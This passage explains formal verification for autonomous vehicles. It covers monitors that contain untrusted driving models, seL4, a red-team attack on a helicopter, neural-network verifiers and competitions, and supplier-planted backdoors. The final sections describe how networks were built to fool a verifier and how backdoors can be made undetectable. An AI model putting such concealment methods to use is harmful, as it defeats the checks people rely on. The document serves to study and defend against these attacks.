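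One example is the timer that enforces an operator's request to stop. The designers want the backup controller to take over if the car hasn't begun to slow within five cycles, and the timer resets whenever the car slows. The design has 48 states, because either of the two controllers may be in charge, a request may be pending or not, the timer has six values, and the car may be slowing or not. The specification is that a car with a pending request eventually stops.

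A model checker would find a fault in this design in a fraction of a second. If the driving model brakes briefly in every fourth cycle and speeds up again in between, the timer never runs out and the car never stops. Testers might never try that sequence if they assumed that a car that starts to slow will keep slowing. The fix is to switch to the backup in any later cycle when the car isn't slowing.

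The method's weakness is how quickly the number of states grows. Adding the distance and the speed to this small design, each as a 16-bit number, raises the number of states from 48 to more than 200 billion. Modern checkers can treat large groups of states as one, but each added variable can still make the task many times larger.

### A proof that the car can always stop

Theorem proving avoids counting states. People write a proof, often using software to help find the steps, and a program called a theorem prover checks that each step follows from the ones before it. The proof for the motorway car is short enough to do by hand.

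The monitor runs once every $T$ seconds. The motor can accelerate the car by at most $A$, and for now the brakes act at once. The monitor lets the driving model keep control for one cycle only if

$$d \ge vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B}.$$

Otherwise the backup controller brakes at $B$. The proof shows that at every check the car still has room to stop, meaning $d \ge v^2/(2B)$. A parked car meets this condition because its speed is zero. The rest of the proof shows that if the condition is true at one check, it is also true at the next, where the distance is $d'$ and the speed is $v'$.

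Suppose first that the driving model keeps control. Whatever it commands, the car covers at most $vT + AT^2/2$ during the cycle and ends it no faster than $v + AT$. Subtracting that distance from the monitor's condition leaves

$$d' \ge \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \ge \frac{v'^2}{2B}.$$

Now suppose that the backup brakes. The car covers $vT - BT^2/2$ and slows to $v - BT$, so

$$d' \ge \frac{v^2}{2B} - vT + \frac{BT^2}{2} = \frac{(v-BT)^2}{2B} = \frac{v'^2}{2B}.$$

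If the car stops partway through a cycle, it has travelled $v^2/(2B)$, which is no more than $d$. The car therefore has room to stop at every check and never passes the obstacle between checks. The proof uses only the limit $A$ from the driving side, and that limit is a property of the motor.

With $v = 30$ m/s, $A = 3$ m/s², $B = 6$ m/s² and $T = 0.1$ s, the monitor needs

$$3 + 0.015 + \frac{30.3^2}{12} \approx 79.5 \text{ metres}.$$

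A car that braked immediately would need 75 metres, so it costs 4.5 metres to allow for any command at all.

The proof assumes that the brakes act without delay. If real brakes take 0.2 seconds to build up force and the engineers leave this out, a car whose backup takes over at the last moment the proof allows will hit the obstacle at about 8.5 m/s. Including the delay raises the required distance to about 85.6 metres.

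Mitsch and colleagues used a theorem prover called KeYmaera to check a richer version, in which a robot moves in two dimensions and may choose any curve within its limits. Their condition rearranges the terms of the same formula but requires slightly more than this distance, so that the robot can't even touch the obstacle. Their first model is narrower than the proof above in that the robot may only stand still, brake fully or accelerate fully.

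Their condition also applies in every direction, since the robot might steer anywhere. On a motorway with a crash barrier two metres to the side, a car following it could drive at only about 4 m/s. A usable monitor for a motorway therefore needs a separate limit on steering, with its own proof.

The car needs more room when an obstacle is moving towards it. *Implicit Definitions with Differential Equations for KeYmaera X (System Description)* (2022) gives a formula for a robot that must have stopped by the time an approaching obstacle could reach it. With the motorway car's figures, the required distance is about 90 metres for someone walking towards the car at 2 m/s and 234 metres for an oncoming car at 30 m/s.

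Since a car that never moved would satisfy the specification, Mitsch and colleagues proved separately that their robot can reach its waypoints and get through intersections.

### NASA's proof for any untrusted controller

The proof for the motorway car covers one vehicle. In 2024, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA published a general rule for Simplex designs, in which a monitor hands control from an untrusted controller to a trusted one. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* describes the rule and applies it to three kinds of drone flight. The researchers proved the rule in PVS, a general theorem prover, using an extension for systems that combine software and motion.

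Slagel and colleagues model the untrusted controller as a black box, and the monitor checks a switching condition $M$ at least once in every interval $\tau$. The designer also chooses a handover condition $G$, which has to be true whenever the trusted controller takes over. The whole system is then safe if the designer can prove three statements:

- The aircraft starts in a safe state in which $M$ or $G$ is true.
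- Whatever the untrusted controller does between two checks, the aircraft stays safe, and if $M$ is false at the end, $G$ is true.
- Starting from $G$, the trusted controller keeps the aircraft safe for as long as it runs.

For the motorway car, $M$ is the 79.5-metre condition and $G$ is $d \ge v^2/(2B)$. A carmaker can retrain its driving model without repeating such a proof, as long as the motor, brakes and monitor stay the same.

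A second rule allows control to be handed back only when $M$ is true again. A third, on recovery, shows that the trusted controller has some way of returning to a state where $M$ is true, but not that it will always do so.

In one of the three examples, an aircraft must stay inside a circular area. The untrusted controller may fly the aircraft in the inner part, and the trusted one takes over in a ring around it. The ring must be as wide as the distance the aircraft can cover between two checks plus two turning radii. With speeds of up to 20 m/s along each axis, a check every half second and a turn rate of 0.5 radians per second, the required width is about 127 metres.

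In another example, one drone follows a second and must not get too close. While proving this case, Slagel and colleagues discovered that they had to limit the time between checks. But the switching distance printed in the version on NASA's website is too short. Suppose both drones fly at between 5 and 20 m/s, the follower can slow down at 3 m/s², the monitor checks every half second and the gap must stay above 10 metres. The switching distance should then be 55 metres, but the printed formula leaves the untrusted controller in charge at 48. If the follower is flying at 20 m/s and the leader at 5, the gap shrinks from 48 metres to 40.5 by the next check. Slowing to 5 m/s uses up another 37.5 metres, which leaves 3.

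This may be a slip in the write-up, and it doesn't affect the general rule. But a proof covers only the formula in the theorem prover, which may differ from the one in the article or in the aircraft's code. Anyone who adopts such a condition should take it from the machine-checked files and test it with numbers first.

The proofs also assume that the untrusted controller can't exceed stated speeds, that the checks happen on time and that the measured positions are right. Slagel and colleagues don't address the many difficulties of deploying such a system in industry. They verified a design, so somebody still has to show that the code on the aircraft implements it.

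### Calculating a backup controller

All these proofs take the backup controller as given, but one that can also steer is hard to design and prove correct. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, have a computer do both at once. Their method takes the vehicle's equations, the region it must never leave, a smaller region for normal operation and a deadline. It searches for controllers that bring the vehicle back to normal operation by the deadline without leaving the safe region.

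The method searches for a function $V$, similar to energy, that shrinks by at least a fixed fraction in each cycle. The states in which $V$ is below a certain value form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. Since $V$ only falls, a vehicle that starts inside the ellipsoid stays inside it. The method makes the ellipsoid as large as will fit in the safe region.

The deadline determines the fraction by which $V$ must fall in each cycle. Suppose the vehicle may start four times as far from its target state as the edge of the normal region. If $V$ grows with the square of that distance, $V$ has to shrink sixteenfold. With a deadline of one second and a cycle of 20 milliseconds, the controller has 50 cycles, so $V$ must fall by about 5.4% in each.

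Adhikary and Dey tested the method in simulations of an aircraft's pitch and of a balancing pendulum. For the aircraft, the method found controllers that recovered within one second. For the pendulum, controllers with a one-second deadline worked only from a range of starting states too small to be useful, but deadlines of 2 and 2.5 seconds gave usable controllers. A designer who requires very fast recovery may therefore have to make the monitor switch earlier.

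The method requires linear equations, in which doubling the input doubles the effect. These describe a vehicle well near one steady condition. A skidding car is far from linear, because turning the wheel further adds little force once a tyre is sliding, and a skid is one of the times a car most needs its backup. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) also aim to generate verified controllers automatically. In *SMC-ES*, they describe the gap between learned control and formal verification as a central open problem.

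### The computer under the monitor

The stopping proof assumes that nothing corrupts the monitor's data and that the check happens every tenth of a second. Neither assumption is certain if the monitor shares a computer with the driving model. If other software changed a distance of 79 metres to 500 in the monitor's memory, the monitor would approve full acceleration even if its own code had no errors.

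A late check is just as dangerous. Suppose the monitor approves a command at 79.5 metres and its next check comes after half a second instead of a tenth. If the car accelerates the whole time, it hits the obstacle at about 15 m/s (54 km/h), even though the backup brakes as hard as it can. Mitsch and colleagues likewise note that their robot would not be safe without a limit on its reaction time, because its control program might never run.

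The kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, is supposed to prevent both. It sets up a table of the memory addresses each program may use, and the processor blocks access to any others. It also decides which program runs next. But nothing restricts the kernel itself, so one fault there can let the driving software into the monitor's memory. The kernels in ordinary operating systems contain millions of lines of code, far too many to prove correct.

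The seL4 kernel has only about 10,000 lines of code. In 2009, Gerwin Klein, Gernot Heiser and their colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research institute, completed a machine-checked proof that its C code does what its specification requires. Testing and use in student projects had already found 16 defects, and the proof work found 144 more. The project took about 20 person-years, much of it spent developing methods and tools that later projects could reuse. Further proofs showed that a program running on seL4 can change only the memory its permissions cover.

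Engineers still have to set those permissions. If they give the driving software direct access to the brake unit, even a correct kernel will allow that access. Memory protection also doesn't guarantee processor time, so engineers have to reserve enough for the monitor and calculate the longest time its check can take.

Neural networks usually run on a separate accelerator chip, and many such chips can write to main memory without going through the processor's table. The original seL4 proof assumed that no device did this unsupervised. A second hardware table can confine the accelerator, but an assessor should check whether the vehicle has one, whether the driving software can alter it, and whether the proof covers it.

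### The red team on the helicopter

Between 2012 and 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to find out whether proofs could protect real vehicles. One of its test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers rebuilt its mission computer's software on seL4 and placed unverified programs, such as the camera software, in separate compartments.

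In 2015, DARPA asked a red team, specialists paid to attack the system, to try to reach the helicopter's flight controls. The team started with control of one compartment, but after six weeks it had failed to get out of it or disrupt the rest of the helicopter.

The red team could run any code it chose in its compartment, much as the driving model is assumed to be able to produce any output. One team's failure over six weeks would be weak evidence on its own, but it supplements the proof because the attack tested the permissions and wiring, where the engineers could have made mistakes that no proof about the kernel would reveal.

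The engineers could isolate most of the helicopter's software instead of proving it correct. A car's driving model can't be isolated so completely, because it has to send commands to the brakes and steering. The kernel can make sure that those commands pass through the monitor, which then has to check whether each one is acceptable.

### Paris Métro line 14

Passengers have depended on proved software since October 1998, when Paris opened the driverless Métro line 14. The manufacturer, Matra Transport, used the B method, developed by the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial, for the software that keeps trains apart, brakes them and controls their doors.

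With the B method, engineers first write an abstract specification, for example that two trains never occupy the same section of track. They then add detail in steps, such as how a train reports its position. At each step, a tool generates the statements that must be true for the detailed version to meet the abstract one, and the engineers prove them. The last version is close enough to ordinary code for a program to translate it. For line 14, the engineers proved roughly 27,800 of these statements for 86,000 lines of code. Matra skipped the usual tests of individual routines in the proved parts, and reported that no errors were found in them during later testing or early service.

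The proofs depended on the processor calculating correctly. Matra guarded against hardware errors separately by adding check codes to the data, so that an error would almost certainly produce an invalid code and make the train brake.

Line 14 is a much easier case than a road. Its trains run on their own track, glass doors keep people off it, and a train that stops in a tunnel is usually safe because the same system holds the next one back. The builders could physically enforce much of what the proofs assumed, whereas a carmaker cannot keep pedestrians on the pavement.

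### The dispute over provably safe cars

David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, argues that proofs can still make self-driving cars significantly safer. His *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* proposes building on a kernel that has been proved correct. Ordinary reliability engineering would provide failure rates for the sensors, the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) would define safe driving, and a short program, also proved correct, would block any command from the neural network that broke those rules. Manheim claims that such a car would not cause crashes, though not that it would never be in one.

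The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich replied that this approach works for known hazards. But the car would also have to detect when something is unlike anything in its training data, and he believes nobody can guarantee that. He concluded that safety in an open world can't be proved. Manheim accepted this in general, but not as an objection to his narrower claim. At Dietterich's suggestion, he added "Modulo Assumptions" to the title, meaning that the guarantee holds only if the assumptions do.

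Another critic objected to Manheim's claim that cars following the rules would "have" accidents only if their sensors were wrong. A slippery road or a misread junction could also lead to an accident, and pedestrians don't follow RSS. Manheim changed "have" to "cause". This change makes the claim easier to defend but less useful, because a car could hit a child who ran out between parked cars and still not count as having caused the crash.

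A third participant doubted that the blocking program could be both provable and practical. They thought it would either restrict the car so much that the car drove badly, or allow commands that nobody could prove safe. Manheim answered that the program would mostly have to limit speed, which is easy to check.

Both can be right, depending on what the engineers assume about other people. To allow for any command from the driving model, the motorway car needs only 4.5 metres of extra room. Allowing for any behaviour by pedestrians restricts the car far more. If someone might step out five metres ahead at any moment, the same formula limits the car to about 25 km/h. A program that assumes pedestrians stay on the pavement could let the car drive at 50 km/h, but its guarantee no longer holds once somebody steps into the road.

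Steve Omohundro, who also works on provable safety, warned that criminals could still use a car that never collides with anything to block roads, steal deliveries, carry explosives or extort money from its owner. He wants manufacturers to analyse every level, from the chips to the law, and to publish certificates that a computer can check.

Manheim replied that guarantees could cover harms in the car's own behaviour, such as blocking a road or driving away from its destination. A car that could verify it was running only trusted code could refuse to start after somebody tampered with it. He thinks other systems should deal with crimes in which the car drives normally, and he doesn't want a car that refuses to carry a passenger because of an unrelated theft.

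Manheim's division is sensible, but refusing to start doesn't help once a car is moving. That safeguard also wouldn't detect a learned goal, because a network with such a goal can be exactly the trusted code the maker installed. Omohundro's point also applies to an operator's request to stop. A no-collision proof doesn't cover whether the car obeys that request, so the engineers have to specify and prove this separately.

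### Assumptions that remain

Dietterich suggested measuring progress by how far engineers can reduce the assumptions behind a proof. They can reduce some of the following assumptions a good deal, but they cannot eliminate any of them.

If the distance sensor overestimates distances by 5%, the motorway car can hit the obstacle at nearly 7 m/s even though the monitor works exactly as proved. Mitsch and colleagues extended their proofs to sensors with a known maximum error, which the monitor can subtract from each reading. The extended proofs still assume that the error never exceeds this maximum, and they don't cover a lorry that the sensor misses completely.

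*Certified Control* argues that the classic monitor is insufficient for autonomous vehicles and proposes that the main controller justify its commands. For example, the controller might submit laser reflections from the road surface as evidence that the lane is clear, and a small trusted program would check them. The design was tried on obstacle detection and lane following, in simulation and on a physical racecar. This design makes the monitor's task easier but still depends on the laser readings being correct.

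**Tyre grip.** The stopping proof, like the RSS distance, depends on a braking rate that the monitor can't fully observe. Mitsch and colleagues describe how to turn a proof into a program that compares the vehicle's real motion with the motion the proof assumed. Such a program would detect an icy road, though perhaps only after the car had begun to brake.

A proof about a program assumes that the processor carries out each instruction correctly and that the brakes respond. Joints can still crack and bits can still flip, so the failure-rate targets and the second channel are still necessary.

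**The specification.** A car that stops on a level crossing satisfies $d \ge 0$. Mitsch and colleagues define "passive safety" as a robot never hitting anything while it is moving, and note that this lets the robot stop where others can't avoid it. Their stronger version also requires the robot to leave an approaching vehicle enough room to brake, but the proof relies on assumptions about that vehicle's brakes and its driver's reaction time.

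*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* suggests letting large AI models draft specifications, provided that independent tools check the drafts for contradictions and trace them back to the system's requirements. This could save a lot of work, but if the requirements omit the operator's right to stop the car, the draft will still pass those checks. Someone who knows what the vehicle's operators need therefore has to check the specification for omissions.

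## Finding out what can be proved about the neural network

The proofs about the monitor treat the driving model as a black box that might issue any command. Engineers would still like to prove something about the model itself, because the monitor enforces only the rules in its specification. If they could show that the model behaves well in some situations, the monitor would have to step in less often, and the model might make fewer mistakes that those rules don't cover.

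A network verifier is a program that checks whether a network's output stays within a stated limit for every input in a stated region. Suppose a small network in the motorway car takes only the speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead, and outputs an acceleration. An engineer could use the verifier to check whether the network always brakes at 5 m/s² or more when the speed is between 25 and 35 m/s and the distance is below 60 metres. Testing can only sample the speeds and distances in that region. The verifier either proves that the network brakes this hard for all of them, finds a counterexample (an input for which it doesn't), or runs out of time.

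### A network small enough to verify by hand

A neural network consists of layers of nodes. Each node multiplies its inputs by trained weights, adds them up and applies a fixed function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1. They might be the readings of two sensors on the same brake pedal. The network has two hidden nodes and one output:

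$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

The output $y$ is the size of the disagreement between the sensors. The engineer wants to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5.

The quickest method is bound propagation, which carries a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. Since both inputs lie between 0 and 1, $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1, as does $h_2$. Their sum is therefore at most 2, which is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 1.5. The bound is loose because it includes the case where both nodes equal 1, which is impossible because one requires $x_1 > x_2$ and the other requires $x_2 > x_1$.

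Branch and bound fixes this by splitting the problem into cases. If $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$, then $h_2$ is zero and $h_1$ is at most 1, so $y$ is at most 1. If $x_2$ is larger, then $h_1$ is zero and $h_2$ is at most 1, so $y$ is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which proves the statement. If the engineer had asked for a limit of 0.9, the verifier would have found the counterexample $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$.

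Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. For any $z$ between −1 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is never more than $(z+1)/2$. Using this line as the upper limit for both nodes gives

$$y \le \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + \frac{x_2 - x_1 + 1}{2} = 1.$$

The inputs cancel because the bound represents how each node depends on them. The best current verifiers combine linear bounds like this one with branch and bound.

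Verification can be slow because a verifier may need to consider two cases for each node whose total could be positive or negative. A network with $n$ such nodes can need up to $2^n$ cases, which is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 nodes. Good bounds let the verifier discard most of these cases without examining them, but no known method is fast for every network.

### The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

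*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to verify neural networks built for a real safety task. The networks were built for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. The original version of ACAS Xu used a lookup table that took more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, its developers trained 45 small networks that needed less than 3 megabytes in total.

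Each network has 300 ReLU nodes and takes five inputs: the distance and angle to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs scores for five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak and strong turns to either side, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Developers had already tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still give a wrong answer for inputs between the tested points.

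Earlier verifiers handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden nodes. Reluplex extends a standard method for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. It lets a ReLU node temporarily have the wrong value, repairs the errors one by one, and splits a node into two cases only if repeated repairs fail.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. They proved for 42 networks that, under two sets of conditions, the network never reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. Another property was that the score for "clear of conflict" should stay below a set value when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 1.5 million splits in total, a tiny fraction of the theoretical maximum.

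Two of the refuted properties show why someone has to interpret a counterexample. One required that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score for a distant, slower aircraft. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks, but the developers decided that this was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so the specification was wrong. The counterexample to the other property was an input on which a network disagreed with the original table. The team had already seen signs of this in simulation and planned to correct it by retraining.

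### What verifiers could do by 2026

Verifiers have since become much faster. A yearly competition, VNN-COMP, runs them on the same tasks, using computers of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven submitted tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Three of the 2026 tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within the limit of 116 seconds per task, including the cases on which Reluplex had run out of time.

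The winner, called α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main part of the competition. Its results on five groups of tasks show how unevenly verifiers perform:

| Networks | Adjustable values per network | Tasks | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
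| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Distance to a vehicle in generated images | 0.5–68 million | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |

The winner proved every statement about the largest network but left over a third of those about the transformers unsettled, although the transformers are about 2,000 times smaller. A network's size matters less than the number of nodes that could be either on or off within the region. If the region contains only tiny changes to one photograph, most nodes stay on or stay off throughout, so the verifier has few cases to check. Transformers, the type of network behind most recent AI models, also contain more complicated functions than ReLU. The organisers of these tasks had removed the easiest ones, so the results somewhat understate the winner's ability.

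Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks. Those results may be correct, but ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other tasks. False proofs are also hard to detect on the transformer tasks, because the tasks' proposers left out images with known counterexamples.

The traffic-sign results are the most relevant to driving. The verifiers checked whether small changes to the brightness of each pixel could make a network recognise a different sign. The winning verifier found such a change in 36 of 45 tasks, and no tool proved a network safe in any of the tasks. One of these networks recognises more than 96% of German test signs correctly, so high accuracy in ordinary tests is a poor indicator of whether such a proof is possible.

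Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list networks trained this way to sort small photographs into ten categories. When the proof had to cover changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, the standard-sized network classified 57% of the unaltered photographs correctly, and the verifier could prove the result for 35%. With changes of up to 2 levels, these figures rose to 84% and 66%.

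### How large driving models are

Carmakers seldom publish the size of their driving models, but some research models give an idea. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski and colleagues, 2016) describes an early end-to-end steering network from Nvidia with about 250,000 adjustable values, well within the range of sizes in the competition. Nvidia's Alpamayo 1, released in January 2026, has about 10 billion, which is about 70 times as many as the VGG-16 classifier and more than 100,000 times as many as the transformers the winner struggled with.

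Nvidia intends developers to use Alpamayo 1 to train smaller models that run in the car. A model with a tenth as many values would still be seven times the size of VGG-16, and it would have to process sequences of images from several cameras instead of one photograph. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* says that verifying large general-purpose models directly poses severe problems, and recommends proving properties of smaller components and the interfaces between them.

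Faster verifiers would reduce this gap, and the progress since Reluplex suggests that they will. But even a verifier that could handle 10 billion values would need a statement worth proving, a way to extend it from one output to a whole drive, and the same arithmetic as the car's computer.

### No formula for a pedestrian

The ACAS Xu properties are easy to write down because each input has a physical meaning. For example, "the other aircraft is directly ahead" can be written as a range of distances and angles. A driving model's inputs are the brightness values of pixels, and nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the images that contain a pedestrian. Carmakers could use such a formula to detect pedestrians and would have less need for a neural network.

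Verifiers therefore usually prove a more limited property, local robustness. They take one photograph, allow every pixel to change by a small amount, and check that the network's output stays the same. The transformer tasks allowed a change of one brightness level out of 255. This covers a little sensor noise, but hardly any of the ways two pictures of a pedestrian can differ. If a pedestrian in a white coat moves one pixel to the left against a dark hedge, some pixels change by perhaps 200 levels. The new image is far outside the range the proof covers, although a person might not notice the difference.

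One way to avoid this problem is to describe the scene instead of the pixels. In the distance tasks from the competition, a generator network takes a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and draws a vehicle that far ahead. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs, so it can check that the estimated distance stays close to the requested one for every value in a range. The winner proved this in 8 of the 21 tasks and found counterexamples in 12.

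This makes the specification meaningful, but the proof then covers only pictures the generator can produce. The competition's pictures were at most 64 pixels wide. If a generator had never learned to produce pictures of overturned lorries, a proof based on it would not cover them. The carmaker would also have to show that the generator's pictures match the real camera's, which it can test but not prove.

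Object detectors and planners are easier to start with. The planner in a modular design receives a list of objects with their positions and speeds, so engineers can specify its required behaviour in metres. A proof about a learned planner would still depend on that list being correct.

### From one output to a whole drive

A proof about every single output doesn't by itself make a drive safe. Suppose a verifier proved that a steering network's error never exceeds 0.1 m/s² of sideways acceleration, which a passenger would barely feel. If the error always pointed the same way and nothing corrected it, after six seconds the motorway car would have moved

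$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.1 \times 6^2 = 1.8 \text{ metres}$$

sideways, enough to put its centre on the lane line.

A network with noticeable errors can also be good enough in use. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) examines two networks that estimate from camera images how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre of the runway. One was slightly biased on one side of the line, and the other made large errors on the opposite side, far from it. Both kept the simulated aircraft on course satisfactorily because the conventional controller that received their estimates could tolerate the errors. This was a statistical study, not a proof, but it shows that a limit on the network's error may be stricter than the vehicle needs.

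Katz and colleagues left open whether an aircraft that followed the ACAS Xu advisories would avoid a collision. Over five years, researchers proved properties of these networks one output at a time. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran then answered the collision question in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022). They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed each advisory at once and an intruder that flew in a straight line. Even under these favourable conditions, they found encounters that ended in a collision. The networks were an early prototype, so this doesn't show that the finished system is unsafe.

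To prove something about a whole drive, a verifier has to track how the network and the vehicle affect each other over time. It starts with a set of possible positions and speeds, bounds the commands the network could give in any of them, and uses the equations of motion to bound the vehicle's possible positions and speeds at the next step. It then repeats this from the new set. If none of the sets includes a collision, the drive is safe for the length of time they cover.

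Each step makes the set slightly too large, and the excess accumulates. If the uncertainty grew by 10% a step, a position known to within 10 centimetres would be known only to within almost 12 metres after 50 steps, or five seconds at ten steps a second. The verifier would then report a possible collision even if none could happen. Dividing the starting set into smaller cells reduces the excess, but the number of cells grows quickly. Dividing position along the road, position across it, speed and heading into ten parts each gives 10,000 cells.

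*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that this kind of problem has its own category in a separate yearly competition. Tools for solving it work reasonably well when the network receives a few numbers, such as position and speed. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) attributes this partly to the networks usually having only a few simple layers.

When a controller acts on camera images, the verifier needs a model of what the camera would show from each position. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses an image generator with extra inputs that vary the appearance of the scene. Its procedure divides the starting states into cells and simulates many drives from each cell to look for a failure. It then computes bounds on the images the generator could produce, then on the actions the controller could take in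 response, and then on the states those actions could lead to.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) removes the extra inputs, so each position always produces the same picture. The verifier then has fewer images to consider, but the proof can't cover different pictures from the same place, such as one in sunshine and one in rain. The paper also gives a rule for dividing the states by how they affect the controller's actions, since moving the vehicle in one direction may change the image much more than moving it in another.

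These methods are promising for limited tasks such as taxiing. In one set of competition tasks, nine tools settled all 60 statements about a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from generated images, though each statement concerned only a single output. Motorway driving also involves other drivers, and no reliable equations describe their behaviour, so a proof about driving in traffic needs assumptions about them, like those in the RSS distance rule.

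### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most verifiers model a network's calculations with real numbers, which can have any number of digits. A car's computer stores each number with limited precision, usually in a format called floating point, and rounds after every step. Suppose a network adds 100 million to an input $x$ between 0 and 1 and then subtracts 100 million. With real numbers, the result is $x$. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart, so the computer rounds the sum back to 100 million and the result is zero. A verifier that uses real numbers could therefore prove that the output is at least 0.5 whenever $x$ is at least 0.5, even though the car's computer would output zero.

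Networks rarely contain such large numbers, and the usual error is tiny, but it can still change the answer when an output is close to a limit. In the 2026 competition, one group of 50 tasks was about adaptive cruise control. The winner reported 34 proofs and the second-placed tool reported 17 counterexamples. These add up to 51, so the two tools must have given opposite answers to at least one task, yet neither lost points. Under the rules described by Ladner and colleagues, a tool still gets its points if the organisers recalculate the output and find that its counterexample falls short of breaking the limit by 0.0001 or less, but the opposite answer doesn't count as wrong.

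An engineer can protect against small errors by proving a stricter limit than the car needs. In the hand-worked network, the proved maximum of 1 is well below the limit of 1.5. But the proof must also cover the version of the network that runs in the car. Developers often convert the weights to 8-bit whole numbers to save time and power. If the weights range from −1 to 1, the conversion can change each weight by up to about 0.004, far more than the usual rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic.

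The verifier may also have rounding errors or bugs. Katz and colleagues regularly measured the accumulated error in Reluplex and corrected it when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct answer. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error, on tasks designed to make counterexamples hard to find.

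The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, was written over two months, mostly by an AI coding assistant. It made no recorded errors in the main part of the competition, but few people would want to certify a car using code that nobody had examined closely. The organisers hope to eventually require each tool to produce a proof that a small separate program can check. A carmaker would then have to trust only the checking program, so it would matter much less who or what wrote the tool.

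Someone who wants a dangerous network to pass can also exploit rounding. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues built networks that a leading verifier wrongly classified as robust. They used the same method to hide a backdoor, a rule that changes the network's output when a trigger appears in the input. Adding very small random changes to the weights defeated their attack, but they expected other attacks to be possible.

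### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors are hard to find even with perfect arithmetic. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network, as a carmaker might buy a driving model from a supplier.

A supplier can add a hidden check to any neural network using a digital signature, the method by which a phone checks that an update comes from its maker. If part of the input forms a valid signature for the rest, the output changes to whatever the supplier wants. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature. A customer who can run the model but not look inside it therefore has no practical chance of finding an input on which it differs from the version without the check, however many test drives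 the customer simulates.

A customer who can examine the weights might notice the hidden check. The second construction prevents this, but only for certain simple networks with one hidden layer of random weights. The supplier follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Nobody can then distinguish the network from one that hasn't been tampered with in a reasonable time, even with all the weights and the training data. Yet the supplier can change the output for almost any input by altering that input slightly in a way only the supplier knows.

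No fast verifier can prove that untampered networks of this kind are robust, because it could then tell them apart from tampered ones, which the theorem rules out. A slow verifier that checked every case could still find the backdoor in a small enough network.

Both constructions assume, as most modern encryption does, that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. They also require the supplier to control the training. Nobody has extended the second construction to networks as complicated as a driving model. The signature version would be hard to use from the roadside, because a signature has to be exact and a camera image contains noise. It is a more realistic threat if the attacker can also alter the data between the camera and the model.

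Later work has looked for ways to remove backdoors without finding them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) describes one. If the correct answer is a linear function $f$ of the input, then $f(x) = f(r) + f(x - r)$ for any $r$. The customer picks a random $r$, asks the model for the answers to $r$ and $x - r$, and adds them, instead of giving the model $x$, which may contain a trigger. The model only receives inputs that look random, so an attacker can't get the trigger to it.

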